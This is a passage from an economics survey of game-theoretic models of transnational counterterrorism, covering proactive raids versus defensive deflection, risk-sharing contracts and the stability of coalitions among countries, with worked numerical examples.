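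Which country goes on the offensive depends on the cost of defence as well as the cost of raids. If governments had only proactive measures, the country with the cheaper raids would carry them out, other things being equal. Here, H acts alone whenever k_H/k_F is less than the ratio of the two countries' savings, 0.94/0.44 = 2.14. Suppose H's raids cost 20 a unit and F's cost 10. H still carries out all the raids, supplying 1.55 units for 30.9, though F could have supplied them for half the price. At the joint optimum, the country with the cheaper raids would carry them out, whatever the defence costs.

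Bandyopadhyay and Sandler compare this with David Ricardo's theory of trade, in which a country may export a good that it makes less efficiently than its trading partner does, if its disadvantage in the other good is even greater. Similarly, a country that is worse at both raids and defence may still be the one that raids, if its disadvantage in defence is large enough.

The country with a comparative advantage in raiding does not always do the raiding. If defence costs r times as much in H as in F, and α is 0, H raids only if its raids cost less than r(r + 2)/(2r + 1) times as much as F's. This limit is 2.14 when r is 3, and 5.2 when r is 9. If H's raids cost 2.5 times as much as F's and its guards cost three times as much, H has a comparative advantage in raiding, but F does the raiding. This is because high defence costs matter only through the attacks and spending they cause, which rise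 less than in proportion to the costs.

A country that is bad at defence can make both of the usual problems less severe. It has the strongest reason to strike, and its strikes reduce the threat that leads both countries to overspend on guards. In the example with raids at 10 a unit, total defence spending falls from 37.5 to 4. The remaining threat of 10.7 is close to the joint optimum of 10, because H bears most of the damage and so ignores little by considering only its own. If defence cost 1 in both countries, each unit cut from the threat would save each country 0.75, and the raids would stop at a threat of 13.3. The two countries' total cost, including raids, would rise from 37.1 to 40.1, even though defence would be cheaper in H.

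### Favourite targets and interests abroad

A bias towards H increases H's incentive to act. With α at 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, the probability of an attack in H rises from 0.75 to 0.8, and a one-unit reduction in the threat becomes worth 0.95 to H and 0.35 to F. Each country spends 15 on defence instead of 18.75, because defence now influences only part of the organisation's choice. A strong enough bias outweighs any advantage H has in defence. If H's defence cost a third as much as F's, H would free-ride if there were no bias, but with α above one third it would gain more than F from weakening the organisation.

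A country's citizens and property abroad matter here, as they do in Sandler and Siqueira's model. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that about 40 per cent of transnational terrorist attacks over the previous decade were on American interests, usually outside the United States. Let δ be the loss a country suffers from an attack in the other country, as a fraction of its loss from an attack at home. Diverting an attack to the other country then saves only a fraction 1 − δ of the loss, so a government behaves as though its defence cost were c/(1 − δ) rather than c. The formulas for a_H, a_F and p still hold with these effective costs in place of c_H and c_F.

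Suppose H loses half as much from an attack in F as from one at home. H's effective cost of defence doubles from 3 to 6, so it cuts its defence from 6.25 to 2.04, and the probability of an attack in H rises to 0.86. Reducing the threat by one unit is now worth 0.99 to H but only 0.27 to F, and F can relax its own defence. F is therefore better off when H has interests on F's territory.

If F has such interests in H instead, F's effective cost rises from 1 to 2, and the value it places on a one-unit reduction in threat rises from 0.44 to 0.82, compared with 0.84 for H. F would then carry out the raids if its costs of doing so were even slightly lower than H's. This illustrates Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's second proposition, that interests abroad can lead even a low-cost defender to go on the offensive, because guards at home cannot protect those interests.

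Bandyopadhyay and Sandler suggest that the US Department of Homeland Security may overspend on defence because the government splits counterterrorism between agencies. The department is not responsible for Americans abroad, so it has no reason to count the attacks that its defences divert to them.

### Countries that fit and one that changed course

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler apply the results to several governments. The United States has long borders and coasts, many interests abroad and an organisation that prefers to attack it, so all three conditions favour the offensive role it took up in Afghanistan in October 2001. The United Kingdom has a long coastline and large foreign interests, and can send forces abroad relatively cheaply. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler put France in a similar position. Defence is costly for Spain, which also lacks cheap means of acting abroad. It took part in the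 offensive against al-Qaeda until the Madrid bombings of 2004 and the change of government. Switzerland and Austria, which did not join the campaign, have few entry points, mountains that make their borders easier to guard, and little ability to project power.

These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler didn't measure what a unit of defence or proactive effort costs any of these countries, and military power alone would predict much the same list. Spain is the most informative case, because the new government changed policy although the length of the country's borders hadn't changed.

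India and Pakistan are a harder case. Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan, has attacked both countries and is widely held responsible for the massacre in Mumbai in November 2008. India was its main target and had many entry points to guard, so on defence costs and bias alone it should have struck the group in Pakistan. By 2009 it had not. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler attributed this to the cost of such raids for India, which they considered extremely high, perhaps infinite, because the raids might start a nuclear war. They expected Pakistan, which could act at lower cost, to do more as splinter groups turned against it.

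India has since used force across the border. In September 2016, days after an attack at Uri killed 19 soldiers, its army struck launch pads beyond the Line of Control that divides Kashmir (Hindustan Times, *In 2016, days after Uri attack, India crossed LoC*, 2026). On 7 May 2025 its air force bombed sites in Bahawalpur and near Muridke, both in Pakistan's Punjab province (Hindustan Times, *Op Sindoor showed how fast IAF can move into combat*, 2026). The target near Muridke was Lashkar-e-Taiba's headquarters (Mishra, *Female IAF Fighter Pilot Was Part Of Strike On Lashkar Headquarters*, 2026).

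The strikes answered the killing of 26 tourists at Pahalgam in April 2025. They led to a short conflict in which the two countries attacked each other's military installations (The Week, *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor*, 2026). India's cost of acting was therefore high but not prohibitive. The model can accommodate this, since a high-cost defender that is also the main target will accept costly raids. But k_H is a constant cost per unit, whereas India faced a small chance of an enormous loss, and both operations followed particular attacks rather than being part of a steady effort.

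### Changing the assumptions

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler checked their main result in three variants of the game, each without bias or interests abroad.

In one variant, raids become more expensive as a country carries out more of them. F's first few raids are then cheap enough to be worthwhile, so both countries carry out raids. The high-cost defender still carries out more if both countries have the same cost schedule. In the running example, H carries out 68 per cent of the raids if the cost of a country's last raid is proportional to the number it has carried out.

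In another variant, defence also weakens the organisation, for instance because guards kill or capture attackers. Governments then have an extra reason to defend themselves, but they can also free-ride on each other's defences, which limits the overspending. The comparison between the two countries keeps the same form, assuming that diverting attacks remains the main benefit of defence. The policy conclusion is less secure, because giving up all defence may no longer be jointly optimal once guards reduce T.

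The remaining variant reverses the stages, so that governments choose defences first and proactive effort second. A government may then defend itself heavily so that its neighbour is left exposed and has to do the raiding. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's condition for H to act is now k_H/k_F ≤ c_H/c_F, which is exactly the Ricardian comparison. A country whose raids cost 2.5 times as much as its neighbour's, and whose guards cost three times as much, would now do the raiding.

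This condition assumes that governments make only small adjustments to their defences, and it can fail if one makes a large adjustment. Suppose T = 100 exp(−m), raids cost 10 a unit in both countries, and defence costs are 3 in H and 1 in F. The equations give defences of 0.70 in H and 2.64 in F, with H doing all the raiding and bearing a total cost of 32.8. But if H raised its defence to just above 2.64, F would become the likelier target and would take over the raids. H's total cost would fall to 17.9, so the original outcome is not an equilibrium. The switch is sudden because a constant cost per raid makes one country do all the raiding. The problem does not arise with the stages in their original order, because each country's share of the attacks is the same whatever happens in the first stage.

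Roy and Paul (2013), in *Terrorism deterrence in a two country framework*, changed a different assumption by letting the organisation choose how much effort to direct at each country. The organisation also knows its own strength, but the governments do not. They found that, with this change, defences are complements for both countries, while proactive measures remain substitutes.

In their equations, this depends on how similar the countries are. If damage rises with the organisation's effort to the power k, both countries match increases in each other's defence as long as F's defence divided by H's lies between 1 − k and 1/(1 − k). If damage rises with the square root of effort, for example, neither country can have more than twice the other's defence. As k approaches 0, extra effort by the organisation achieves almost nothing and the range shrinks to equal defences, so unequal countries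 respond to each other in opposite ways, as they do in Bandyopadhyay and Sandler.

### An agreement limited to defence

In the main model, defence is pure waste for the two countries together, so a treaty to give it up looks attractive and might be easier to negotiate than a joint offensive. The following calculation uses Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model but is not a result of their paper. It assumes that the countries can enforce limits on defence and that each still chooses its own proactive effort.

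Suppose T = 100 exp(−m) and raids cost 10 a unit in both countries, but H is a very poor defender, with c_H = 9 and c_F = 1. Without an agreement, the attack occurs in H with probability 0.9, H does all the raiding, and the countries' total cost is 34.8.

The formula for p is undefined when neither country has any defence, so the effect of a ban depends on where attacks then go. If attacks split equally between the two countries, H's expected damage per unit of threat is 0.5, and H no longer saves anything on guards. H wants the raids to stop when the threat has fallen to 20, twice the level without the treaty. F wants the same amount of raiding, so the two might share it in any proportion, but neither wants more. The total cost rises to 36.1.

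If the countries instead cut their defences almost to nothing while keeping F's nine times as large as H's, the attack still happens in H with probability 0.9. H continues to raid heavily, and the total falls to 33.1.

| | No agreement | No defence, equal split | Defences cut in proportion | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive effort | 2.29 | 1.61 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| Remaining threat (T) | 10.1 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
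| Cost of raids | 22.9 | 16.1 | 22.0 | 23.0 |
| Spending on defence | 1.8 | 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| Total cost | 34.8 | 36.1 | 33.1 | 33.0 |

The ban removes a waste of only 1.8, but it also weakens H's incentive to fight the organisation. F's guards pushed nearly all the damage onto H, which was unfair to H but made it fight almost as hard as a joint government would have. With the damage spread evenly, neither country has enough reason to fight that hard.

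The two governments would also disagree about the ban. It would raise F's cost from 1.9 to at least 10, and lower H's from 32.9 to 26.1 if H did all the raiding, or further if F did some. H could not compensate F out of its gains, because the ban would raise their combined cost. The proportional cut makes both better off, lowering H's cost to 32.0 and F's to 1.1.

A complete ban sometimes helps. With defence costs of 3 and 1, it would lower the total from 37.1 to 36.1, because the countries waste more on guards when they are more evenly matched. On these numbers, a ban followed by an equal split of attacks raises the total only if defence costs at least 4.5 times as much in H as in F. With costs of 9 and 1, a ban would still lower the total if at least 58 per cent of the attacks continued to fall on one country.

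The proportional cut is better in theory but would be very hard to maintain. Suppose H has agreed to 0.001 units of defence and F to 0.009. By secretly adding 0.009 units, at a cost of 0.08, H could cut its risk from 0.9 to 0.47 and save 4.7 in expected damage. The lower the agreed defences, the smaller the breach needed to upset the balance, so inspectors would have to detect very small amounts of spending.

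### Paying for damage instead of limiting guards

In *Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets*, Lee (2013) assumed that nobody can verify a target's defence spending or the quality of its defences, and asked whether a contract based on attacks could work instead. In Lee's model, the organisation first learns how much an operation would cost it and secretly decides whether to start one. Several identical targets then choose their defences, and the organisation attacks the weakest.

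Because the organisation always picks the weakest target, a target can escape attack by defending itself slightly better than the others. If all the targets had the same defences, each would gain by adding slightly more, so they have no equilibrium in fixed levels of defence and must randomise. On the whole they defend too much. If they coordinated their defences, the organisation would attack more often, but the targets would stop spending money on futile attempts to outdo one another.

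Even if the targets coordinate, they still have trouble committing to strong defences. The organisation decides whether to start an operation based on the defences it expects, so the targets would like to deter it by promising strong ones. But once they believe an attack is unlikely, they have less reason to keep paying for guards, and the organisation knows this. Lee's best outcome requires the targets both to coordinate and to keep their promise.

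A risk-sharing contract can achieve the best outcome, as long as that outcome still leaves some chance of an attack. The targets agree in advance on payments among themselves that add up to zero. These payments must make each target indifferent between being the victim and being spared, so that nobody gains by staying just ahead of the others, and must also give the victim a strong reason to stop the attack.

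An invented example shows how both can hold. A successful attack on either of two countries does damage of 100, and at the best level of defence half of all attacks succeed. The organisation's possible operating costs are spread evenly upwards from zero. Under the contract, the country that was spared pays the other 25 after any attack, successful or not. The attacked country loses 75 if the attack succeeds and gains 25 if it fails, so on average it loses 25, the same as its neighbour. It is still 100 better off if the attack fails than if it succeeds.

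The payment after a failed attack is essential, but the countries may be unable to verify which of them was the target. The target is clear when guards stop attackers at the gate, but may not be when police break up a plot months earlier, and a government could invent or exaggerate a plot to collect the money. If the countries cannot verify the target of a failed attack, they can make payments only after successful ones. In the example, the spared country would then pay 50, so that the two shared the damage equally. This ends the race, but stopping an attack is worth only 50 to the country that does it, and defences end up too weak to discourage the organisation as much as the countries would like.

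Lee argues that this problem is worse between states than between private firms in one country, because states rely more on detecting plots early. States can also refuse to join the contract or withdraw later. A target that left could defend itself slightly better than the rest and avoid both the attacks and the payments.

Lee's targets have no proactive measures, but the countries in Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model do. There, sharing damage equally would have the same effect as the ban on defence followed by an equal split. With defence costs of 9 and 1, neither country would spend anything on diverting attacks, H would raid less, and the total cost would again be 36.1. The total would fall to 33.1 if H bore 90 per cent of all damage, wherever it occurred, and F bore 10 per cent, because both would give up their guards while H kept raiding. Nobody would need to inspect defences or identify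 the targets of failed plots, since neither country would save anything by secretly adding guards. However, H would have to be willing to pay for 90 per cent of the damage after an attack in F.

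## When a small coalition harms its own members: Das and Roy Chowdhury

When the organisation targets more than two countries, some governments will usually stay out of an agreement, and they may respond to it by doing less themselves. Das and Roy Chowdhury found that this response can leave the members of a small coalition worse off than if there were no coalition. They also derived deflection from the organisation's costs, so their model can be used to work out when defence in one country sends attacks to another. They circulated the paper in 2008 and published a later version in *Economic Inquiry* in 2014.

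### How the organisation chooses its attacks

In the first stage, all governments simultaneously choose their defence, sᵢ, and proactive measures, zᵢ. The organisation sees these choices and then decides how much attack (people, weapons and planning), xᵢ, to direct at each country. Expected damage in country i, F(sᵢ, xᵢ), increases with attack and decreases with defence. More defence also reduces the damage that each further unit of attack would do.

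The organisation wants to maximise total damage minus its own costs. Some costs, such as getting people and weapons into a country, arise only in that country. These are c(xᵢ), which rises at an increasing rate with xᵢ, the amount of attack in country i. Other costs, such as running training camps, are shared by attacks everywhere. These are C(Z + α, X), where X is the total amount of attack, Z is the countries' combined proactive effort and α measures the organisation's weakness. Several of these letters had other meanings in the earlier models. Raids and frozen bank accounts increase Z, which makes every further unit of attack more expensive.

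The organisation adds attacks on country i until

F_x(sᵢ, xᵢ) = C_X(Z + α, X) + c′(xᵢ).

The left-hand side is the damage done by the last unit of attack, and the right-hand side is the cost of that unit, first in shared resources and then in the country itself. More proactive effort by any government raises the right-hand side for every country, so attacks fall in all of them.

Extra defence by Country 1 lowers the left-hand side of Country 1's equation only, so the organisation attacks Country 1 less. This affects Country 2 only through the shared marginal cost, C_X, which may change because the organisation now launches fewer attacks in total. Attacks on Country 2 rise if C_X increases with total attacks, stay the same if C_X is constant, and fall if C_X decreases with total attacks.

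Made-up numbers illustrate the three cases. At first, each additional unit of attack does damage of 20 in either country. The organisation launches 12 units in total, which makes its shared marginal cost 14. The last unit sent to a country also has a local cost equal to the number of units sent there. The organisation sends 6 units to each country, because the damage from the last unit then equals its cost (20 = 14 + 6). Country 1 then strengthens its defences, which reduces the damage from a unit of attack there to 17.

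| Shared marginal cost, as total attacks increase | Attacks on Country 1 | Attacks on Country 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change, in all three cases | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Rises by 1 per unit | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Stays constant | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Falls by ¼ per unit | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

In the second row, the smaller campaign lowers the shared marginal cost from 14 to 13, so a seventh unit becomes worth sending to Country 2. The cost could fall if the organisation had only a few skilled bomb-makers and Country 1's defences freed some of their time. In the last row, the smaller campaign raises the shared marginal cost to 15.5, and Country 2 gains from Country 1's guards. The cost might rise if the organisation got better at mounting operations as it mounted more of them.

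When the shared marginal cost rises more steeply, a larger share of the attacks withheld from Country 1 goes to Country 2. In the limiting case, which Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman model, the organisation has a fixed budget and all of those attacks go to Country 2.

### The objection to assumed spillovers

In their probability functions, Sandler and Siqueira assumed that defence in one country makes the organisation concentrate more on the others, and that proactive measures are strategic substitutes. Das and Roy Chowdhury objected that either assumption could be false, though both seem natural. Even if both are true, the size of the spillovers may depend on the organisation's costs, so a change in those costs could make the assumed functions wrong. They compared this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of policy forecasts that assume people will behave as they did in the past,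 when a new policy may change their behaviour.

The table supports the first point, since the same defensive measure can raise or lower attacks on a neighbour. But to keep the mathematics manageable, Das and Roy Chowdhury then made a strong assumption of their own, that the shared marginal cost is constant, as in the third row. This removes deflection from the rest of their analysis, so their results on coalitions leave out the defensive race that worried Sandler and Arce.

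When the shared marginal cost is constant, one country's defences do not affect attacks on any other. A coalition that already sets its proactive measures jointly would therefore gain nothing by also setting its defences jointly, because each member's own choice is already best for the group. If the shared marginal cost rose with total attacks, governments acting alone would defend too much, and joint decisions would correct this; if it fell, they would defend too little.

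### Fear and the value of another raid

Each government minimises the damage it expects plus the cost of its two kinds of measure. An extra unit of proactive effort, whoever supplies it, cuts attacks on every country by 1/(c″ − F_xx). Here c″ is the rate at which the local marginal cost rises, and F_xx is the rate at which the damage from a further unit of attack changes as attacks increase. The saving to country i is therefore

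F_x / (c″ − F_xx).

Das and Roy Chowdhury assume that c″ and F_xx are constant, so the value of another raid depends on F_x, the damage done by the last unit of attack.

F_xx can be positive or negative because a larger campaign has two opposite effects. Damage includes public fear as well as deaths and destroyed property, and fear is contagious, so each further attack may do more harm than the one before. This is the marginal fear effect. But a larger campaign is also easier to detect, which lowers its chance of success.

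In the next table, the first unit of attack does damage of 10 and c″ is 1. The damage from each further unit either falls or rises by one half.

| Attacks on the country | Saving from another raid if further attacks do less harm | Saving from another raid if further attacks do more harm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7 | 26 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 24 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 22 |

If a neighbour's raids reduce attacks from 6 to 4, a country's own raids become more valuable in the middle column and less valuable in the last. When each additional attack does less harm than the one before, preventing an attack is worth more in a small campaign than in a large one, because the attack prevented would have done more harm.

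Defence also matters. When its neighbours raid more, a government cuts its own guards because it expects fewer attacks. With fewer guards, each attack does more damage, so preventing attacks becomes more valuable. This gives the government a reason to match its neighbours' raids. The overall response has the same sign as

(c″F_sx)²/A − F_xx,

where F_sx measures how much defence reduces the damage from a further unit of attack. A is a positive number that is larger when the cost of defence rises more steeply. The first term comes from the cut in guards and is never negative. Proactive measures are strategic complements if the whole expression is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Das and Roy Chowdhury describe the marginal fear effect as weak in the former case and strong in the latter.

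So proactive measures are substitutes, as in most other models, only if fear grows fast enough to outweigh the effect of the cut in guards. When the organisation is stronger, which the model represents by a lower α, governments always add guards. They also raid more if this marginal fear effect is strong, but less if it is weak.

Some of these results agree with Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's. If two countries differ only in the cost of defence, the one with the higher cost posts fewer guards and carries out more raids. In Das and Roy Chowdhury's model, this happens without any deflection, because a poorly defended country suffers more from each attack.

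The two models can give different results for the organisation's favourite target. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler found that the organisation's bias towards a country strengthens that country's reason to strike. In an extension by Das and Roy Chowdhury, the organisation values damage in one country more than in the others. That country always defends more, but it raids more only if the marginal fear effect is strong. If the effect is weak, the country already faces so many attacks that the last ones add little damage, and it raids less than the others.

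It would therefore help to know which case is more realistic. Das and Roy Chowdhury cite research on depression, anxiety and drinking among Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and on the economic cost of the conflict in the Basque Country. This research is good evidence that terrorism does more than physical damage, but it does not show whether the tenth attack does more additional harm than the ninth, which determines the sign of F_xx.

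### The joint optimum and the brink of panic

At the joint optimum, total proactive effort is higher than when governments act separately, and every country spends less on defence because it faces fewer attacks. If the countries are alike, each also raids more. If they differ and the marginal fear effect is strong, some may raid less while others raid much more. Das and Roy Chowdhury assume that countries can compensate one another, so that all agree to the plan.

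In one version of the model, governments can reach the joint optimum without any agreement. Each additional attack at first does less harm than the one before, but beyond some level fear takes hold and each does more. The organisation therefore chooses between a small campaign and a much larger one that causes panic. It prefers the large campaign if the countries' combined proactive effort is below a critical level. At exactly that level it is indifferent, and Das and Roy Chowdhury assume it chooses the small one.

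In a simple case, two countries need six raids between them to prevent panic. Each country loses 10 in a small campaign or 40 in a large one, plus z² if it carries out z raids. If each carries out three, each loses 9 + 10 = 19. Neither will cut back, because even one raid fewer would bring on the large campaign, and neither gains by doing more. Das and Roy Chowdhury call this a brink-of-panic equilibrium. The countries' total loss of 38 is also the lowest they could achieve by acting jointly.

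The countries may still need to coordinate. Two raids by one country and four by the other would also be an equilibrium, but the total loss would be 40, because the cost per raid rises with the number a country carries out. If each expected the other to do nothing, neither would act and each would lose 40, since a country that prevented panic by itself would lose 36 + 10 = 46. A credible announcement that both intend to carry out three raids each would prevent these outcomes, because neither would want to break its word.

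### Coalitions that leave some countries out

Das and Roy Chowdhury next let M of the I countries form a coalition. All the countries are alike. The coalition chooses its members' measures jointly, and each outsider chooses its own at the same time. Each member now raids until the cost of its last raid equals M times its own saving from that raid.

The members raid more than before, total proactive effort rises, and every country spends less on defence. Outsiders always benefit, because each faces a weaker organisation even if it keeps its own measures unchanged, and it can adjust them if that suits it.

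Whether the members benefit depends on how outsiders adjust their own raids. If the marginal fear effect is weak, outsiders raid more, and the members gain from both their own cooperation and the outsiders' extra raids. If the effect is strong, outsiders raid less, which cancels part of what the coalition achieves. The members still pay the full cost of their own extra raids and may end up worse off than with no coalition. Das and Roy Chowdhury concluded that a coalition may need a critical mass of members to benefit them.

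The 2008 paper illustrates this with an example in which defences are fixed. Damage in a country is εx + x²/4, where ε is the damage from the first unit of attack, the organisation's local cost is x²/2 and a country's raids cost λz²/2. There are 28 countries, with ε = 20, α = 2 and λ = 65. Das and Roy Chowdhury report that in a coalition of three, each member's cost is 1.37 times what it would be without a coalition. Members of a coalition of four also lose, and five is the smallest size at which members gain.

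However, these numbers break one of the model's own rules, which is that attacks cannot be negative. Setting the organisation's marginal benefit equal to its marginal cost gives ε + x/2 = Z + α + x, so

x = 2(ε − α − Z).

One more unit of raids removes two units of attack from every country, and the last unit of attack does damage of ε + x/2. An outsider therefore chooses its effort, z_o, so that λz_o = 2(ε + x/2). A member counts the benefit to all M members, so its effort is M times as large. Total effort is then (I − M + M²)z_o, and substituting this into the equation for x gives

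z_o = (4ε − 2α) / (λ + 2(I − M + M²)).

With three members and the paper's numbers, each outsider's effort is 76/133 = 0.57 and total effort is 19.4. The attack level in each country is 2(20 − 2 − 19.4), or about −2.9. The damage formula converts this negative level into a benefit of 55 per country. With five members the imaginary benefit grows to 165, which is why a coalition of that size appears to make its members better off.

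If attacks cannot be negative, the example has no definite answer. Total effort of 18 is enough to stop every attack, and with three members there are many equilibria in which the countries supply exactly that amount. If the members split their part equally and the outsiders do the same, a member's cost can be anywhere from about 25 to 111, compared with 29.5 when there is no coalition. Changing ε and α would not solve the problem, because when λ is 65 and α is not negative, the formula for attacks always gives a negative number for a coalition of three.

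### A corrected example

The conclusion still holds. The following figures come from a recalculation, not from the paper. The recalculation uses the same formulas and 28 countries, but with ε = 1, α = 0 and λ = 100.

Without a coalition, each country's effort is 4/(100 + 56) = 0.0256. Total effort is 0.718, so attacks on each country are 2(1 − 0.718) = 0.564. These attacks cause damage of 0.564 + 0.564²/4 = 0.644. Raids cost each country 100 × 0.0256²/2 = 0.033, which brings its total cost to 0.677.

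If two countries form a coalition, an outsider's effort is 4/(100 + 60) = 0.025 and a member's is 0.05. Total effort is 26 × 0.025 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.75, and attacks fall to 0.5. The damage to each country is 0.5 + 0.5²/4 = 0.5625. Each member's raids cost 100 × 0.05²/2 = 0.125, which brings its total to 0.688. Compared with having no coalition, each member saves 0.081 in damage but spends an extra 0.092 on raids.

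| Number of members | Effort per member | Effort per outsider | Attacks on each country | Cost per member | Cost per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 0.0256 | 0.564 | – | 0.677 |
| 2 | 0.0500 | 0.0250 | 0.500 | 0.688 | 0.594 |
| 3 | 0.0714 | 0.0238 | 0.381 | 0.672 | 0.446 |
| 4 | 0.0889 | 0.0222 | 0.222 | 0.630 | 0.259 |
| 5 | 0.1020 | 0.0204 | 0.041 | 0.562 | 0.062 |

The critical coalition size is three. With six or more members, the formulas again give negative values for attacks, so they no longer apply. Even when a coalition benefits its members, outsiders do much better than members. These results do not establish whether members would choose to stay.

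The pair's loss is less than 2 per cent in this example, but it can be larger. If λ were 60, a pair would just stop all attacks, yet each member's cost would be 0.133 instead of 0.106, an increase of 26 per cent.

In this example, the critical size depends only on the cost of raids and the number of countries, provided attacks stay above zero, because ε and α cancel out. With λ at 100, a pair gains if there are no more than 18 countries in total. A coalition needs three members to gain when there are 28 countries and four when there are 36, because more outsiders cut back.

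### Where the loss comes from

Each outsider reduces its effort by only 2.5 per cent when the pair forms, but the 26 outsiders together cancel about a third of the pair's extra effort. If each outsider had kept its effort at 0.0256, the pair would have chosen almost the same amount as before, 0.049 each, and each member's cost would have fallen to 0.646.

The pair also does more than is good for it. It chooses at the same time as the outsiders, so it takes their effort as given and ignores how its own raids affect that effort. If the two members could commit publicly before the others chose, they would choose 0.033 each. Their cost would then be 0.673, which is lower than under a full joint effort and slightly below the 0.677 they would face without a coalition.

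Economists knew of a similar loss among firms. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) models several firms that merge and then compete as one against the rest, with every firm choosing its output at the same time.

Some of these mergers reduce the merging firms' combined profit, because the merged firm cuts its output to raise the price and its rivals respond by producing more.

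Countries that cooperate on a public good may not benefit, even if they can commit first. *Potentially Harmful International Cooperation on Global Public Good Provision* (Buchholz, Cornes and Rübbelke, 2012) studies climate protection coalitions whose members subsidise one another's contributions. The coalition sets the subsidy rate first, and members and outsiders then decide how much to contribute. In the paper's main example, when countries give equal weight to their own consumption and to the public good, a small subsidy benefits the members only if they outnumber the outsiders by more than one, so a coalition among 28 countries would need at least 15 members.

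A smaller coalition would gain by penalising its members' contributions, because outsiders would then contribute more. Buchholz and colleagues found that this can reduce the total supply of the public good and leave outsiders worse off. In Das and Roy Chowdhury's model, outsiders always gain, partly because the coalition cannot commit to doing less.

In the corrected example, a single pair that acts jointly harms itself because the many countries outside it each act alone. If all 28 countries formed pairs, and each pair considered only its own two members, they could stop the attacks completely. In the equilibrium where all the countries do the same amount, each country's cost would be 0.064, the same as at the joint optimum of all 28 countries.

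This fits a general result in *Is it Harmful to Allow Partial Cooperation?* by Beaudry, Cahuc and Kempf (2000), which considers games in which every player belongs to one of several coalitions of equal size. Such partial cooperation can be worse than none only if an action's spillovers on the player's own group and on other groups have opposite signs. Proactive measures help both, so partial cooperation on them cannot be worse than none. Defence, however, might help one and harm the other. If a group of countries shared an outer border, stronger controls there could protect all the members while deflecting attacks to other groups. Each group would then have a reason to fortify itself more than its members would separately. Beaudry and colleagues showed that everyone ends up worse off than without cooperation if, at the joint optimum, the total harm to other groups outweighs the benefit within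 the group.

Strategic complements protect the members in Das and Roy Chowdhury's model, but not in every game. Quérou (2026), in *Group-level cooperation*, analysed two groups, only one of which cooperates, and found that cooperation can also backfire with complements. This can happen when cooperation leads the members to do less, for instance because their activities harm one another. The other group then does less too, and the members lose if they benefited enough from that group's activity. Proactive measures avoid this problem because each member's raids help the rest, so cooperation leads the members to do more. When cooperation does backfire, Quérou found that the members would be better off if they could commit beforehand not to cooperate, even if they had to give something up to do so.

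## Which coalitions hold together: Rossi de Oliveira, Faria and Silva

Das and Roy Chowdhury worked out when a coalition leaves its members better off than they would be with no coalition, but a member might do better still by leaving. In *Transnational Terrorism*, Rossi de Oliveira, Faria and Silva (2018) looked for stable coalitions. They found that with proactive measures, the full coalition is unstable, and partial coalitions are stable only if spillovers are small enough. With defensive measures and identical countries, only the full coalition is stable.

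Rossi de Oliveira and Silva later described the defensive result as a stable coalition of three nations. If those three are all the countries in the game, the result does not show that twenty governments would keep to an agreement on defence.

### Why raids and guards give opposite results

An invented example with three identical countries reproduces both results. Attacks on country i are

tᵢ = 10 − xᵢ − e(xⱼ + xₖ),

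where x is how much of the measure each country takes and e is the spillover. If e is positive, x is a proactive measure, and if e is negative, x is defence. Each country loses ½tᵢ² in damage and ½xᵢ² in costs. Coalition members minimise their combined loss, and an outsider minimises its own.

| Loss per country | Full coalition | Member of a pair | Outsider facing a pair | No coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
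| Proactive, small spillover (e = 0.25) | 15.4 | 15.9 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| Proactive, large spillover (e = 1) | 5.0 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Defensive (e = −0.25) | 40.0 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 44.4 |

In the defensive case, each member of the full coalition has 4 units of guards. A country that leaves raises its guards to 6.4, because it now ignores the harm from attacks they divert to the others. If the others stayed at 4, leaving could cut its loss from 40 to 36. But they raise their own guards to 5.6, partly because more attacks now come their way (defence is a strategic complement here) and partly because they no longer take the departing country's losses into account. Its loss rises to 40.9, so it would rather stay.

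Proactive measures are substitutes, so the other countries' response can leave a country better off for quitting the coalition. With the large spillover, a country that leaves cuts its effort from 3 to 1.7, and the other two raise theirs from 3 to 3.3 because the organisation is now stronger. The leaving country's loss falls from 5 to 2.8. The remaining pair then breaks up too, because each member loses 6.9 in the pair but would lose 6.3 with no coalition. Das and Roy Chowdhury found the same kind of loss. With the small spillover, the pair survives because its members lose slightly less than they would with no coalition, and the third country prefers to stay out. In this example, a pair is stable for spillovers up to about 0.57.

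Oliveira and colleagues also found that both proactive effort and terrorist activity fall as the spillover grows, whether or not the countries cooperate. In the example with no coalition, raising e from 0.25 to 1 cuts each country's effort from 4 to 2.5. Attacks on each country also fall from 4 to 2.5, because each raid now protects the other countries as much as the country that launches it. When countries differ in size, a larger spillover from the smaller country leads the larger ones to do less, and the smaller country responds by doing more.

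Adding a fourth country to the defensive example, with the same spillover, makes the full coalition unstable, because each member would lose 47.1 and a country that left would lose 45.6. A coalition of three is stable, with the fourth country outside.

Some defensive coalitions might hold together at any size. Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, cite a proof by Weikard that the full coalition is the only stable one if each enlargement benefits the members, old and new, as a group and harms the countries outside. The countries sharing an outer border in the previous section's example might be in this position. In the example, by contrast, a defensive pair helps the outsider, because its members post fewer guards and so deflect fewer attacks.

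### A game that ends with retaliation

In their later paper, Rossi de Oliveira and Silva looked for something that could hold a larger coalition together and added a stage in which its members strike back after an attack. They also allowed for backlash, as when terrorists attacked American and British interests after the 1986 American raid on Libya, which Britain partly supported.

The game has five stages. Countries first decide whether to join the coalition. The coalition and each outsider then choose proactive effort, p, and after that defence, d. The organisation sees these choices and chooses its attacks, t. Finally, the coalition decides how much its members will retaliate. The letters have different meanings here than in the earlier games.

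With R as the members' total retaliation and rᵢ as country i's part of it, a member's payoff is

βR − ½rᵢ² − θtᵢ − ½dᵢ² − ½pᵢ².

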